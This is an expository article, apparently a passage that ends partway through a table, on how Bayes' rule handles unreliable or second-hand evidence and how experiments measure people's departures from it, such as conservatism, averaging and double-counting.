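# How people combine unreliable evidence with prior beliefs, compared with Bayes' rule

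## What does Bayes' rule require when evidence may be wrong?

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Psychologists and economists use it as a standard for human judgement. They tell people how probable something is to begin with, show them some evidence, ask how probable it is now, and compare the answers with the formula's result. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a review of this research for economists, counts as a bias any departure from correct reasoning about probabilities or from updating by Bayes' rule.

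Much everyday evidence comes from sources that are sometimes wrong, such as witnesses, medical tests, newspapers and colleagues. It deserves some weight, but less than evidence that is certain to be right. Some experimenters find that people's confidence rises too much when such evidence supports what they already believe, while others find that it hardly rises. To assess either finding, we first need to calculate how much confidence should rise under Bayes' rule.

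### The odds form of the rule

Suppose an engineer judges from a pump's age and pressure readings that there is an 80% chance it is leaking. This is her prior, the probability she gives the hypothesis H, that the pump is leaking, before she gets new evidence. An inspector then examines the pump and reports either "leaking" or "sound". His reliability is 70%, meaning that he is right 70% of the time whether the pump is leaking or sound. Her posterior is the probability she gives H after hearing his report.

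The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of H given the evidence E is the share of cases with E that are also cases of H:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The top of that fraction equals P(H) × P(E | H), and the same reasoning holds for not-H. Dividing the expression for H by the one for not-H removes P(E), which is often hard to know, and leaves:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

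The left side of the equation is the posterior odds. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, and the last is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes this ratio as the degree to which the hypothesis predicts the evidence better than its negation does.

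The engineer's prior of 80% is equivalent to odds of 4 to 1. The inspector says "leaking" for 70% of leaking pumps and 30% of sound ones, so that report has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.33. It raises her odds to 9.33 to 1, a probability of 90%. If he says "sound", the ratio is 30/70 and her odds fall to 1.71 to 1, a probability of 63%, so she should still think a leak more likely than not.

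The two reports are equally strong evidence, although the supporting one raises her probability by about 10 percentage points and the contrary one lowers it by about 17. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. On the log-odds scale (natural logarithms here), she starts at 1.39 and moves by the same 0.85 in either direction, to 2.23 or 0.54. A given change in log-odds produces a smaller change in probability when the probability is near 0 or 1, so a person who moves up 10 points on supporting evidence and down 17 on contrary evidence may be weighing the two equally. Moving 13 points each way would give more weight to the supporting report.

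A report of "sound" would change the engineer's confidence more than a report of "leaking", but it is also less likely. Before the inspector speaks, she should expect him to say "leaking" with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, and "sound" with probability 38%. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by these probabilities, is 80%, the same as her prior. If she expected the inspection to make her more confident on average, her plan for updating would be wrong.

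When a source is right 70% of the time, a particular report from him has a 70% chance of being right only for a person with a 50% prior. For the engineer, a report of "leaking" has a 90% chance of being right, and a report of "sound" has a 37% chance. These average to 70% when weighted by how often she expects each report.

If the inspector is right 50% of the time, he says "leaking" as often for sound pumps as for leaking ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and she should stay at 80% whether or not he agrees with her. If he is right 35% of the time, each report is evidence for the opposite. A report of "leaking" has a likelihood ratio of 35/65, about 0.54, and should lower her estimate from 80% to 68%, while a report of "sound" should raise it to 88%. He is as useful as an inspector who is right 65% of the time, provided she knows to interpret his reports this way.

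### Hits and false alarms

So far one number has described the inspector, because he errs equally often on leaking and on sound pumps. Real sources rarely err equally often in both cases, so the likelihood ratio depends on two numbers, the hit rate (how often he says "leaking" when the pump leaks) and the false-alarm rate (how often he says it when the pump is sound). The three inspectors below all score 70% on a test with equal numbers of leaking and sound pumps.

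| Inspector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Engineer's posterior after "leaking" | Posterior after "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 70% | 30% | 90% | 63% |
| Alarmist | 95% | 55% | 87% | 31% |
| Cautious | 45% | 5% | 97% | 70% |

The alarmist's "leaking" is weak evidence because he says it so readily, but his "sound" should reverse the engineer's opinion. The cautious inspector's "leaking" is stronger evidence than his "sound". Accuracy can mislead even more than this. Among pumps like the engineer's, of which 80% leak, a man who always says "leaking" without looking is right 80% of the time. That is higher than all three inspectors' test score, yet his reports give no information about whether a particular pump leaks.

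Much of the careful work on this problem comes from the study of court testimony. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), Schum and Martin took the two rates from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how willing he is to report one of them. Testimony from a witness with poor eyesight who is reluctant to give it can be as strong as the same testimony from a sharp-eyed witness who is eager to give it. Schum and Martin also showed that testimony against a witness's own preference deserves the extra weight that people intuitively give it. The alarmist's report of "sound" would be an example if his firm did the repairs.

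### Second-hand observations

Often the source reports only a fact that bears on the hypothesis. The report may then be wrong, and even a true report may point to the wrong conclusion. Suppose that 80% of leaking pumps have a puddle under them, and that 20% of sound pumps have one too, from condensation. If the engineer saw a puddle herself, the likelihood ratio would be 4 and her probability of a leak would rise from 80% to 94%. But she is away, and a colleague who is right about puddles 70% of the time phones to say that there is one.

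What she has is a report of a puddle, which could have come about with or without a puddle. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, a study for the US Army of how intelligence analysts might handle doubtful reports, gives the formula. With D for the event and D* for the report of it:

P(D* | H) = P(D* | D) × P(D | H) + P(D* | not-D) × P(not-D | H)

If the pump leaks, the chance of the telephone call is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.62. If the pump is sound, it is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.38. The call's likelihood ratio is therefore 0.62/0.38, about 1.6, and the engineer should raise the probability of a leak from 80% to 87%. The natural shortcut of multiplying the original likelihood ratio of 4 (0.8/0.2) by the colleague's 70% reliability gives 2.8, which is much too high.

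The report is weaker evidence than either link alone, since the colleague's own ratio is 2.33. The report's ratio can't exceed that figure, however strong the sign. If the puddle were replaced by a nearly conclusive sign, present in 99% of leaking pumps and 1% of sound ones, the likelihood ratio would be 99 for someone who saw it but only 2.3 for someone who heard about it from the same colleague. So an unreliable reporter weakens strong evidence far more than weak evidence, which is one of the less intuitive consequences of the rule. The result is the same whichever link is the weak one, since a 70/30 sign from a reporter who is right 80% of the time also gives a ratio of 0.62/0.38. Schum and Martin derived this more generally, for chains in which each step depends only on the step next to it.

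They also pointed out that an event's likelihood ratio doesn't show how common the event is. A sign that appears in 40% of leaking pumps and 10% of sound ones has a ratio of 4, and so does a sign that appears in 4% and 1%. The two signs are equally strong evidence for an eyewitness. The figures below show how strong each is when reported second-hand, with the puddle for comparison.

| Sign present in leaking / sound pumps | Ratio if seen directly | Ratio if reported by the colleague | Engineer's posterior after the report |
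|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 4 | 1.63 | 87% |
| 40% / 10% | 4 | 1.35 | 84% |
| 4% / 1% | 4 | 1.04 | 81% |

When the sign is rare, nearly every report of it is a false alarm. In a leaking pump, the colleague correctly reports the rarest sign 2.8% of the time and wrongly reports it 28.8% of the time. When a source makes errors this often, its reports of rare events are almost useless, even if those events would be strong evidence if known for certain.

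All of this assumes, as Johnson states explicitly, that the colleague's mistakes depend only on whether there is a puddle. The assumption fails if, for example, the colleague can hear the pump hissing and is more inclined to see a puddle when he does. Schum and Martin therefore allow the hit and false-alarm rates to differ according to whether the hypothesis is true. The report can then be stronger evidence than the event it describes, because the reporter's behaviour also provides evidence about the hypothesis.

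### Several reports with a common origin

Suppose two inspectors, each right 70% of the time, both say "leaking". The engineer can't tell from their agreement alone whether their errors are independent, meaning that for a pump in a given state, one man's mistake makes the other's no more likely. If the errors are independent, she multiplies the two ratios to get 5.4 and raises her probability of a leak from 80% to 96%. If the second man merely read the first one's notes, his report has a ratio of 1, and she should stay at the 90% she reached after the first report.

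A more common situation lies between these, where several people looked at the same thing. Suppose two colleagues, each right 70% of the time and making errors independently, both report the puddle. If the reports were separate evidence, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1.63 × 1.63, or 2.7. The correct ratio is 2.4, because both reports bear on the leak only through the puddle, and the first has already made the puddle more likely. More reports of the puddle push the ratio towards 4 but never past it, because they can only establish that there is a puddle, and some sound pumps also have puddles.

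*A Problem in Cascaded Inference* (Schum and Kelly, 1973) derives the likelihood ratios for any number of unreliable sources that confirm or contradict one another about a single event. The more reliable the first source is, the less the next one adds. For example, after a report from a colleague who is right 95% of the time, agreement from a colleague who is right 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Double-counting therefore causes the most error when the first source is reliable.

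People double-count overlapping evidence. Schum and Martin had 20 people weigh testimony in which two witnesses of similar credibility said the same thing. When participants judged each piece of testimony as a whole, they gave the second witness almost the same weight as the first. When they instead estimated the separate probabilities that go into Bayes' rule and the researchers combined them, the second witness's weight fell well below the first's. The participants evidently understood the overlap but didn't account for it when judging the testimony as a whole.

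### Why this rule and not another

One family of arguments that beliefs should obey Bayes' rule appeals to coherence, using bets as examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a person who is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident of its denial. She will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one bet pays out, so she spends $105 to get $100 and loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch Book.

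A bookmaker can also guarantee a loss for someone whose beliefs are coherent at each moment but who plans to revise them in some way other than by Bayes' rule. In an example from Talbott (2001), a bettor gives claim T a probability of 20% and claim S a probability of 50% given T, but plans to raise her probability for S to 60% if she learns that T is true. A bookmaker sells her, for 2 cents, a bet that pays 10 cents if T is true. He also pays her 50 cents for her promise to pay him $1 if S is true, and this deal is cancelled if T is false. If T is true, he sells her the same promise for 60 cents, which she now thinks is fair. The two promises offset each other, so she loses 10 cents on them and gains 8 cents on the first bet, for a net loss of 2 cents. If T is false, she loses the 2 cents she paid for the first bet.

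One objection to the betting argument is that a person can be confident and still hate betting. Another is that losing money is a practical fault and doesn't show whether a belief is reasonable. The second objection has led many philosophers to argue from accuracy instead. They usually measure accuracy with a penalty that grows with the distance between a stated probability and the truth, such as the square of that distance. Before the inspector speaks, the engineer can calculate the expected penalty for each way of responding to him. It is 0.143 if she follows Bayes' rule and 0.160 if she ignores him and stays at 80%. If she disregards her prior and adopts his reliability, going to 70% when he says "leaking" and 30% when he says "sound", it is 0.210, so in this example she would do better to ignore him.

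Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that the plans for updating with the best expected accuracy are exactly those that follow Bayes' rule (*Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011). This holds for any "strictly proper" measure of accuracy, meaning that if you calculate expected scores using any set of probabilities, that set itself scores best. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew reached the stronger conclusion that for anyone who plans to update differently, some other combination of prior and plan is more accurate in total however the world turns out.

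Both kinds of argument depend on conditions. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, points out that the betting theorem fails unless the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. Greaves and Wallace's argument requires this too, and also requires that whatever one learns is true. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, found that when the conditions fail, a person who learns P should update on the fact that she learned P, and not on P itself. For the engineer, this means updating on her colleague's report of a puddle and not on the puddle itself, which may not exist. She can be sure that he made the report, and he either made it or did not, so the ordinary theorems apply unchanged if she treats his words as her evidence.

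### Where the numbers come from

None of these arguments determines what the prior should be. An engineer who began at 20% and heard the same inspector say "leaking" should end at 37%, and she would be following Bayes' rule as correctly as her colleague who ends at 90%. Subjective Bayesians accept this and allow any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians want a further constraint, roughly that one should spread probability evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some of them. They have long disagreed about how to apply that principle.

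The likelihoods can be just as open to dispute, even when a problem appears to state them. McKenzie, in a survey of research on judgement and decision making, discusses a puzzle by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A cab was in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, and a witness says the cab was Blue. When the court tested him, he identified each colour correctly 80% of the time. People's median estimate of the probability that the cab was Blue is 80%. Bayes' rule seems to give 41%, since prior odds of 15 to 85, multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 4 (80% to 20%), are about 0.7 to 1.

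Michael Birnbaum objected in 1983 that the court had tested the witness on equal numbers of Green and Blue cabs. A witness who knows that most cabs in the city are Green, and who wants to be right as often as possible, will say "Blue" only when he is fairly sure. This makes his false alarms much rarer, and Birnbaum calculated that the probability that the cab was Blue is then 82%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 26 instead of the 4 in the simple reading. He argued that 41% is correct only under one theory of the witness, and that the problem doesn't specify which theory to use. He did not suppose that the participants had reasoned about the witness's strategy in this way. A similar objection applies to the prior, because the proportions of Green and Blue cabs on the road at night may differ from those in the city as a whole.

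Where they can, experimenters set the prior and the likelihoods themselves, by drawing balls from containers of known composition or having a computer produce reports that are right with a stated probability. Bayes' rule is then a sound benchmark to the extent that participants believe what they are told about the setup. Outside such experiments, people usually have to judge a source's reliability for themselves, sometimes from the same report they are trying to weigh.

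## How is a departure from the benchmark measured?

Experimenters who want to fix both the prior and the likelihoods usually use the urn task, in which people judge which of two containers a sample came from. Benjamin repeats an example from the psychologist Ward Edwards, a pioneer of this research in the 1960s. One urn holds millions of poker chips, 70% of them red and 30% blue, and a second urn holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. The task is to judge the chance that the chips came from the mostly red urn.

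Each chip is as strong as a report from the 70% reliable inspector, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. Each of the four remaining red chips multiplies the odds by 70/30. Together they multiply the odds by about 30, which makes the correct answer 97%. Most people say 70% or 80%. This is underinference, which means treating evidence as weaker than its likelihood ratio warrants. Psychologists of the time called it conservatism.

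Edwards first found the effect in a complicated task with four hypotheses and twelve kinds of observation (*Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, a 1965 report for the US Air Force). He and Lawrence Phillips suspected that the task's difficulty was to blame, so they looked for the simplest task they could find. For each of 24 bags, five students watched an experimenter draw 20 chips and revised their estimates after each chip. Four of the five responded to a bag with 70 chips of one colour and 30 of the other as though the split were somewhere between 50–50 and 56–44. In problems where Bayes' rule gave more than 99.9%, the students said 80% to 90%.

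Phillips and Edwards (1966) reported three further experiments in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* and again usually found underinference. It was about the same for different priors and stayed constant as chips accumulated, but it was smaller when each chip was weaker evidence.

### Separate weights for the evidence and the prior

To say how far an answer departs from the benchmark, most economists use an equation that David Grether introduced in 1980:

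log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

Bayes' rule is the case where c and d are both 1. A person underinfers if c is below 1 and overinfers if it is above 1. If d is below 1, she gives the prior too little weight, which is base-rate neglect. In Edwards's example the prior odds are even, so their logarithm is zero and d has no effect. The correct log-odds are 3.39. An answer of 70% has log-odds of 0.85, so c is 0.85/3.39, or 0.25. For an answer of 80%, c is 0.41.

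With unequal priors, a single answer can't separate the two weights. Suppose the engineer from the previous section, who starts at 80%, hears the 70% reliable inspector say "leaking" and goes to 85% instead of the correct 90%. She may have used her prior correctly and given the report a weight of 0.41, or used the report correctly and given her prior a weight of 0.64. To tell these apart, researchers need answers to several problems with different priors, or to problems with even priors, where only c affects the answer. Many early studies instead used the accuracy ratio, the log-odds people reported divided by the correct log-odds, which depends on both c and d when priors are unequal.

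Someone can give too little weight to both the evidence and her prior, because c and d in Grether's equation needn't add up to a fixed total. An engineer with both weights at 0.7 gives the report and her prior the right weight relative to each other, but she ends at 83% because she underweights both. Estimates of d mostly fall below 1, as a later section reports, so people who underweight evidence usually underweight their priors too.

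### Separate weights for supporting and contrary evidence

A single c can't show whether people favour evidence that supports what they already think. Benjamin therefore gives the evidence one weight when the prior is even, another when the evidence supports the prior, and a third when it goes against the prior. Inference is prior-biased if the supporting weight is at least as large as the even-prior weight, the even-prior weight is at least as large as the contrary weight, and the three are not all equal. Some experimenters have estimated these weights, and their results come later.

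Under this definition, someone can favour supporting evidence without overreacting to it. Suppose the engineer uses her prior correctly but gives supporting reports a weight of 0.9 and contrary ones 0.5. A report of "leaking" raises her confidence from 80% to just under 90%, slightly less than Bayes' rule requires. A report of "sound" lowers it from 80% to 72%, when it should fall to 63%. Over a run of mixed reports, her confidence will be too high because she gives the contrary ones too little weight. To show that supporting evidence moves people too much, an experimenter has to find a supporting weight above 1.

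The equation must also include d, the weight on the prior, even when the researcher is not interested in d itself. Consider an engineer who starts at 80% and weighs every report correctly, but gives her prior a weight of 0.8. A report of "leaking" takes her to 88%, and a report of "sound" takes her to 57%. A researcher who measured only how far she moved from 80% in log-odds would conclude that she gave the supporting report a weight of 0.67 and the contrary one 1.33. She would seem biased against her own opinion, when her only mistake was to give the prior too little weight. Some writers use "confirmation bias" to mean a d above 1, but that concerns the weight of the prior, not how people read new evidence.

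### How large is the departure?

Benjamin pooled urn experiments from 16 papers. For the problems with even priors, he plotted the log-odds that participants reported against the correct log-odds. The slope of the line through the points is an average c. It was 0.20 across all these problems and 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. In the 16 problems where people saw only one signal, such as a chip, the average c was 0.70, and in the seven of those with payment it was 0.86.

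The error is modest in the single-signal figures. After one red chip from Edwards's urns, the correct answer is 70%, while a c of 0.70 gives 64% and a c of 0.86 gives 67%. The much lower figures come from problems with more evidence. Kahneman and Tversky gave people two decks of cards, in which a given symbol marked two-thirds of one deck and one-third of the other. The samples varied in size, but their proportions were always two to one.

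| Sample | Correct answer | Median answer | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 2 | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 against 4 | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 40 against 20 | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

The answers hardly change, and c falls because the correct answer moves away from them. People seem to have looked at the proportion in the sample, although only the surplus of one symbol over the other matters. Two red chips out of two are exactly as strong evidence as 51 out of 100. Other experimenters have found that sample size does affect people's answers, but less than it should. Benjamin therefore treats c as a description of answers to particular problems, not as a fixed trait of human reasoning.

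The same habit can produce overinference. Griffin and Tversky asked participants about samples containing seven to ten signals of one kind out of twelve. When the two possible sources produced that signal 60% and 25% of the time, median answers ran from 60% to 90%, far below the correct 95% to 99.9%. When the sources produced it 60% and 50% of the time, median answers were only slightly lower, from 55% to 85%, which was above the correct 54% to 80%. Participants paid too little attention to how much the sources differed, so they underrated strong evidence and overrated weak evidence. Edwards had also found that people inferred too much from nearly worthless evidence.

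These averages are of limited use for judging how people treat evidence that supports an existing belief, because they come from problems with even priors, in which no hypothesis is favoured. They also hide differences between people. An average of 0.70 could mean that everyone moves seven-tenths as far as Bayes' rule requires, or that seven people in ten follow the rule and the other three ignore the chip.

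### Equal steps on a probability scale

Whether people appear to favour supporting evidence can depend on the choice of scale. Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018), in *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, asked 297 students in Denmark to estimate the chance that they had scored in the top half of their group on a test. The students then received six signals, each right 70% of the time, and gave a new estimate after each one. On average, their estimates moved by about the same number of percentage points whatever their prior, although Bayes' rule requires the largest moves when the prior is near 50%.

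Imagine someone who always moves 8 points, up or down. The table gives the weight that her answers imply if d is 1.

| Prior | Correct posterior after a supporting signal | Her posterior | Implied weight, supporting | Implied weight, contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 58% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 90% | 88% | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 2.00 | 0.80 |

At 50% she has no favoured view for a signal to support or contradict, so the first row shows only the two directions. She treats supporting and contradicting evidence alike in percentage points, but in log-odds she underinfers at 50% and shows strong prior-biased inference at 90%. Her answers depart from Bayes' rule, but the cause may just be a habit of moving the slider a fixed distance. A researcher who reports only the weights will make such a habit look like a preference for evidence that agrees with her prior.

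### Careless answers

Random mistakes have the opposite effect. Near the top of the scale there is much more room to err downwards than upwards, so mistakes lower the average. Suppose nine in ten people in the engineer's position follow Bayes' rule exactly and the tenth picks a number at random. The average answer after "leaking" is then 86% instead of 90%, and after "sound" it is 62% instead of 63%. These averages imply a weight of 0.54 on the supporting report and 1.07 on the contrary one. So a group in which nobody discounts supporting evidence can appear to discount it by nearly half. The median answer would be almost unaffected, which is one reason to prefer it.

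Mistakes on this scale are realistic. In Buser and colleagues' experiment, about 10% of the revisions went in the wrong direction and another 25% were zero. Both became more common in the last rounds. Buser and colleagues suggest that participants may have become bored, or may have made more mistakes as their beliefs approached the ends of the scale.

### Reluctance to give extreme answers

People may also reach the right conclusion but be unwilling to state it. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, gave 26 students the heights of people drawn from one population, either men or women, and asked for the odds on which it was, using a scale that ran up to a million to one. Their answers were close to Bayes' rule until the correct odds reached about 10 to 1, and beyond that they fell increasingly short. A single height that strongly favored one population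 produced the same shortfall as several weaker ones that together gave the same odds, which suggests that the shortfall didn't come from combining the evidence.

Once the odds pass 10 to 1, a person will seem to give contrary evidence more weight than supporting evidence, because a supporting height moves her further into the range where her answers lag behind Bayes' rule, while a contrary one moves her back towards the range where they are accurate. Du Charme found that when the odds were already high, the likelihood ratio implied by the students' answers to the same height was lower by a factor of about 1.5.

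But when Du Charme set the starting odds at 100 to 1, the students revised almost correctly up to nearly 1,000 to 1. They were resisting moves of more than about tenfold from the starting odds, not simply avoiding large numbers.

The form of the answer also makes some difference. In an experiment by Mary Ann Swain and Edwards, described in Edwards's Air Force report, some students gave probabilities by distributing 100 washers over two pegs, others stated odds aloud, and others set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. They responded to a 70–30 bag as if it were 55–45, 56–44 and 57–43 respectively, so answering in odds, which have no upper limit, brought them only slightly closer to Bayes' rule.

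Paying people for accuracy can distort their answers. Phillips and Edwards found that answers came closest to Bayes' rule when the payment rose in a straight line with the probability given to the correct bag, though many of those answers were too high. Under this scheme, anyone who thinks one bag is even slightly more likely maximises her expected payment by giving it a probability of 100%. This incentive to exaggerate may have partly offset underinference, so the closer match to Bayes' rule isn't good evidence of better reasoning.

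Benjamin accepts that reluctance contributes to the results but argues that it can't explain all of them. If it were the only bias, two problems with the same correct answer would get the same response. Griffin and Tversky posed four problems in which the surplus was always three, with samples ranging from 3 out of 3 to 10 out of 17. The correct answer was always 77%, but people gave less extreme answers for the larger samples.

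### Priors that participants don't hold

Participants may not believe the prior they are given. In the experiment with five students, the experimenter first asked for their own estimates and, if these differed from the proportion of bags of each type, explained why the proportion was the better figure. A student might accept the explanation and still privately favor a different estimate.

Suppose an experimenter tells someone that the prior is 70%, but she believes it is 60%. She then sees a supporting signal that is right 70% of the time, and correctly works out a posterior of 78% from her own prior. The experimenter expects 84%, and if he assumes that she used the signal correctly, he will calculate a d of 0.48. She would appear to neglect the base rate because she did not believe the figure he gave her.

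Asking people for their own prior avoids this problem but creates another. If someone believes 80% but carelessly enters 85%, her next answer will still start from 80%. A supporting signal will then seem to have moved her too little, and a contrary one too much. Such slips push the estimate of d downwards, and they are hard to avoid in experiments where each answer serves as the prior for the next. Möbius and colleagues addressed this in a study of beliefs about performance on an IQ quiz. Some participants had received harder versions of the quiz, which changed how well they thought they had done but was unrelated to slips in entering a number. The researchers got results similar to those of the ordinary method when they used only the differences in prior belief that came from quiz difficulty, so slips had little effect on the results in that study.

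### Doubting the experimenter

Edwards had noticed that his students behaved as though they didn't believe the stated contents of the bags. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, propose that participants may really have a similar doubt, and that it may be reasonable. The participant sees only a chip that the experimenter says was drawn at random, and the experimenter may be unreliable. The chip therefore counts for less, like any second-hand report.

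Participants who suspected that the draws weren't random would often have been right. Corner and colleagues point out that experimenters in the classic studies could choose a chip by touch while pretending to draw at random. Phillips and Edwards's five students saw only eight different sequences of chips, repeated across 24 bags, and none reported noticing the repetition.

Corner and colleagues simulated a participant who follows Bayes' rule but thinks the experimenter reports the true draw only 60% of the time. After ten red chips in a row from a 70–30 bag, she would be 83% sure that the bag was mostly red, compared with 99.98% if she trusted the experimenter. Edwards's students gave answers close to 83% when the evidence was overwhelming. Much milder doubt is enough to explain the result for single signals. After one signal from a 70–30 urn, a participant who thought the experimenter was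 right 86% of the time would answer 64%, the same as a c of 0.70.

The simulation also produces more underinference for 70–30 bags than for 60–40 bags, as Phillips and Edwards had found, but the difference is tiny. The assumed 60% reliability implies a c of 0.19 for 70–30 bags and 0.20 for 60–40 bags. Sample size is a more serious problem. If participants discount each chip separately by the same amount, c should stay the same however many chips they see, but in Benjamin's pooled data it falls as the number of chips grows. Someone who suspected that the experimenter had arranged the whole sequence would behave differently, because more chips from the same source could not remove that doubt. Corner and colleagues assumed independent doubts about each draw because a participant cannot know how the experimenter might be cheating.

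*The importance of being conservative* argues more generally for caution, because data outside the laboratory are often doubtful or overlapping, and people who take them at face value tend to become too confident. A habit of discounting evidence might therefore serve people well in ordinary life but look like an error in an experiment where the data are as good as the experimenter says.

Corner and colleagues showed that doubt about the experimenter could produce underinference, but they collected no new data from participants to test whether it does. They suggest letting participants draw the chips themselves, which should eliminate underinference if this doubt is the cause.

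## Do people discount unreliable evidence correctly when told how reliable it is?

When an experimenter states how reliable a source is, people don't have to estimate it themselves. If the two hypotheses also start out equally likely, the prior has no effect, so the experiment tests only how people use reliability. In such experiments, people give more weight to more reliable sources, as Bayes' rule requires, but the difference is usually too small because they tend to give too little weight to highly reliable sources and too much to barely reliable ones.

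### Agents who sometimes lie

Johnson, whose formula for second-hand reports appeared earlier, tested 22 soldiers who had just trained as image interpreters. Each problem showed two urns. One held 75, 85, 90 or 95 red balls out of a hundred and the rest blue, and the other had the colours reversed. A coin toss decided which urn the balls came from. An agent then reported the colour of one ball or of five, and the soldiers knew how often he told the truth, which was 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the time. They named the urn they thought more likely and gave the odds in its favour.

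The soldiers chose the less likely urn only once in 1,320 problems, but the odds they gave were less accurate. When the agent was fully reliable, their odds were generally too low, which is the usual underinference. They lowered their odds for less reliable agents, but not by enough, and for the agent who was 60% reliable their odds were generally too high.

Afterwards, 20 of the 21 soldiers whose answers Johnson analysed described much the same method, which was to work out the odds as though the report were true and then multiply them by the agent's reliability. Johnson checked this by taking the odds each soldier gave for a fully reliable agent and multiplying them by each other agent's reliability. The results had an average correlation of 0.80 with the odds the soldiers actually gave, compared with 0.31 for Bayes' rule.

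The table shows what the method gives for a single ball if the soldier starts from the correct odds.

| Urns | Agent's reliability | Correct odds | Odds from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75–25 | 90% | 2.3 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 75–25 | 60% | 1.2 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 95–5 | 90% | 6.1 to 1 | 17.1 to 1 |
| 95–5 | 60% | 1.4 to 1 | 11.4 to 1 |

Multiplying causes little error when the ball is weak evidence. When the ball is strong evidence and the agent is unreliable, multiplying gives odds eight times too high, because it ignores the chance that the agent saw a blue ball and said "red". All of Johnson's agents were right more than half the time. If an agent were right only half the time, the report would be worthless, but multiplying would still give odds of 9.5 to 1.

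The soldiers' actual errors were smaller than the table suggests, because they often started from odds that were too low, which partly offset the effect of multiplying. When their answers to doubtful reports came close to Bayes' rule, it was partly because these two mistakes offset each other.

Johnson describes two studies from 1971 with similar results. Snapper and Fryback gave people data from a source of known reliability and suggested that these people were multiplying, but didn't compare this rule with others. Schum, DuCharme and DePitts flashed the evidence so briefly that participants were unsure what they had seen, so the participants themselves were the unreliable observers. The participants' estimates were again too high, most of all for the strongest evidence. They evidently didn't realise that the same loss of reliability should weaken strong evidence more than weak evidence.

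### Averaging

Another shortcut is to average what different sources suggest. In *Combining information from sources that vary in credibility*, Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) asked people to value used cars using the "blue book" value, a standard published price, and an estimate from a friend who had examined the car. The friend's knowledge of mechanics varied. Under an averaging rule, the weights on the two figures add up to one, so as the friend's knowledge increases, the estimate counts more and the blue book value counts less.

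Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) found that the weight people gave an estimate depended mainly on the source's expertise. A source's bias also had more effect when the source was more expert. An averaging rule can explain this if people correct the estimate for bias before they weight it. For example, if they add $300 to an estimate from a friend of the buyer, the correction raises their valuation by $240 when the estimate has a weight of 0.8, but by only $60 when it has a weight of 0.2. Judges who took the buyer's point of view gave more weight to the lower estimate, and those who identified with the seller gave more to the higher one.

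Averaging is the wrong way to combine a prior probability with a report. Under Bayes' rule, a report adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prior, so a change in the base rate should shift the log-odds of the answer equally for good and bad sources. Averaging makes the base rate matter less when the source is better. It is a sensible way to combine two estimates of a price, though, and Bayes' rule also gives a weighted average if the errors in both estimates follow a bell curve.

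In 1983 Birnbaum and Barbara Mellers tested whether averaging or Bayes' rule better describes how people judge probabilities. They gave people a base rate and a source's opinion, and varied the base rate and the source's hit and false-alarm rates. People used all of this information, including the base rate, but averaging described their judgements better than Bayes' rule did, even when the rule was adjusted to allow for people inferring too little from evidence.

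When evidence supports a prior belief, Bayes' rule and averaging can disagree about the direction of change. If the engineer is 80% sure of a leak and a 60% reliable inspector says "leaking", Bayes' rule says her confidence should rise to 86%. If she averages her 80% with his 60%, her confidence will fall. A later section covers whether people do this when they hold a prior of their own.

### Sources that carry no information

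The simplest case is a source that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers, because it should be given no weight. *How does explicit reliability guide choices?* (Ota, Ciston and colleagues, 2026) reports five online experiments, with 140 participants in total, that included such sources. On each trial, the computer picked red or blue at random as the correct colour. Participants scrolled through six squares, each showing one source's prediction of the colour, with that source's reliability printed above it as a percentage. They then chose a colour and immediately learned whether they were right.

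Each experiment used three reliability levels, one of which was always 50%. In some experiments, the other two levels were 55% and 65%. Other experiments replaced one or both of these with 45% or 35%, which are just as informative once the prediction is reversed. The instructions explained this and told participants to ignore a 50% source because it was no better than a coin flip.

Participants made the same choice as a Bayesian observer on 69% to 84% of trials, depending on the experiment. Agreement was lowest in the experiment where every informative source was usually wrong, and highest in one where every informative source was usually right. The table compares these two experiments, which had 32 participants each. The effect is the change in the log-odds of choosing a colour for each extra square of that colour. The last column shows the effect minus that of the 50% sources in the same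 experiment.

| Label on the source | Effect of one more square | Effect beyond that of a 50% source |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.73 | 1.39 |
| 55% | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 50% (with 55% and 65%) | 0.34 | 0 |
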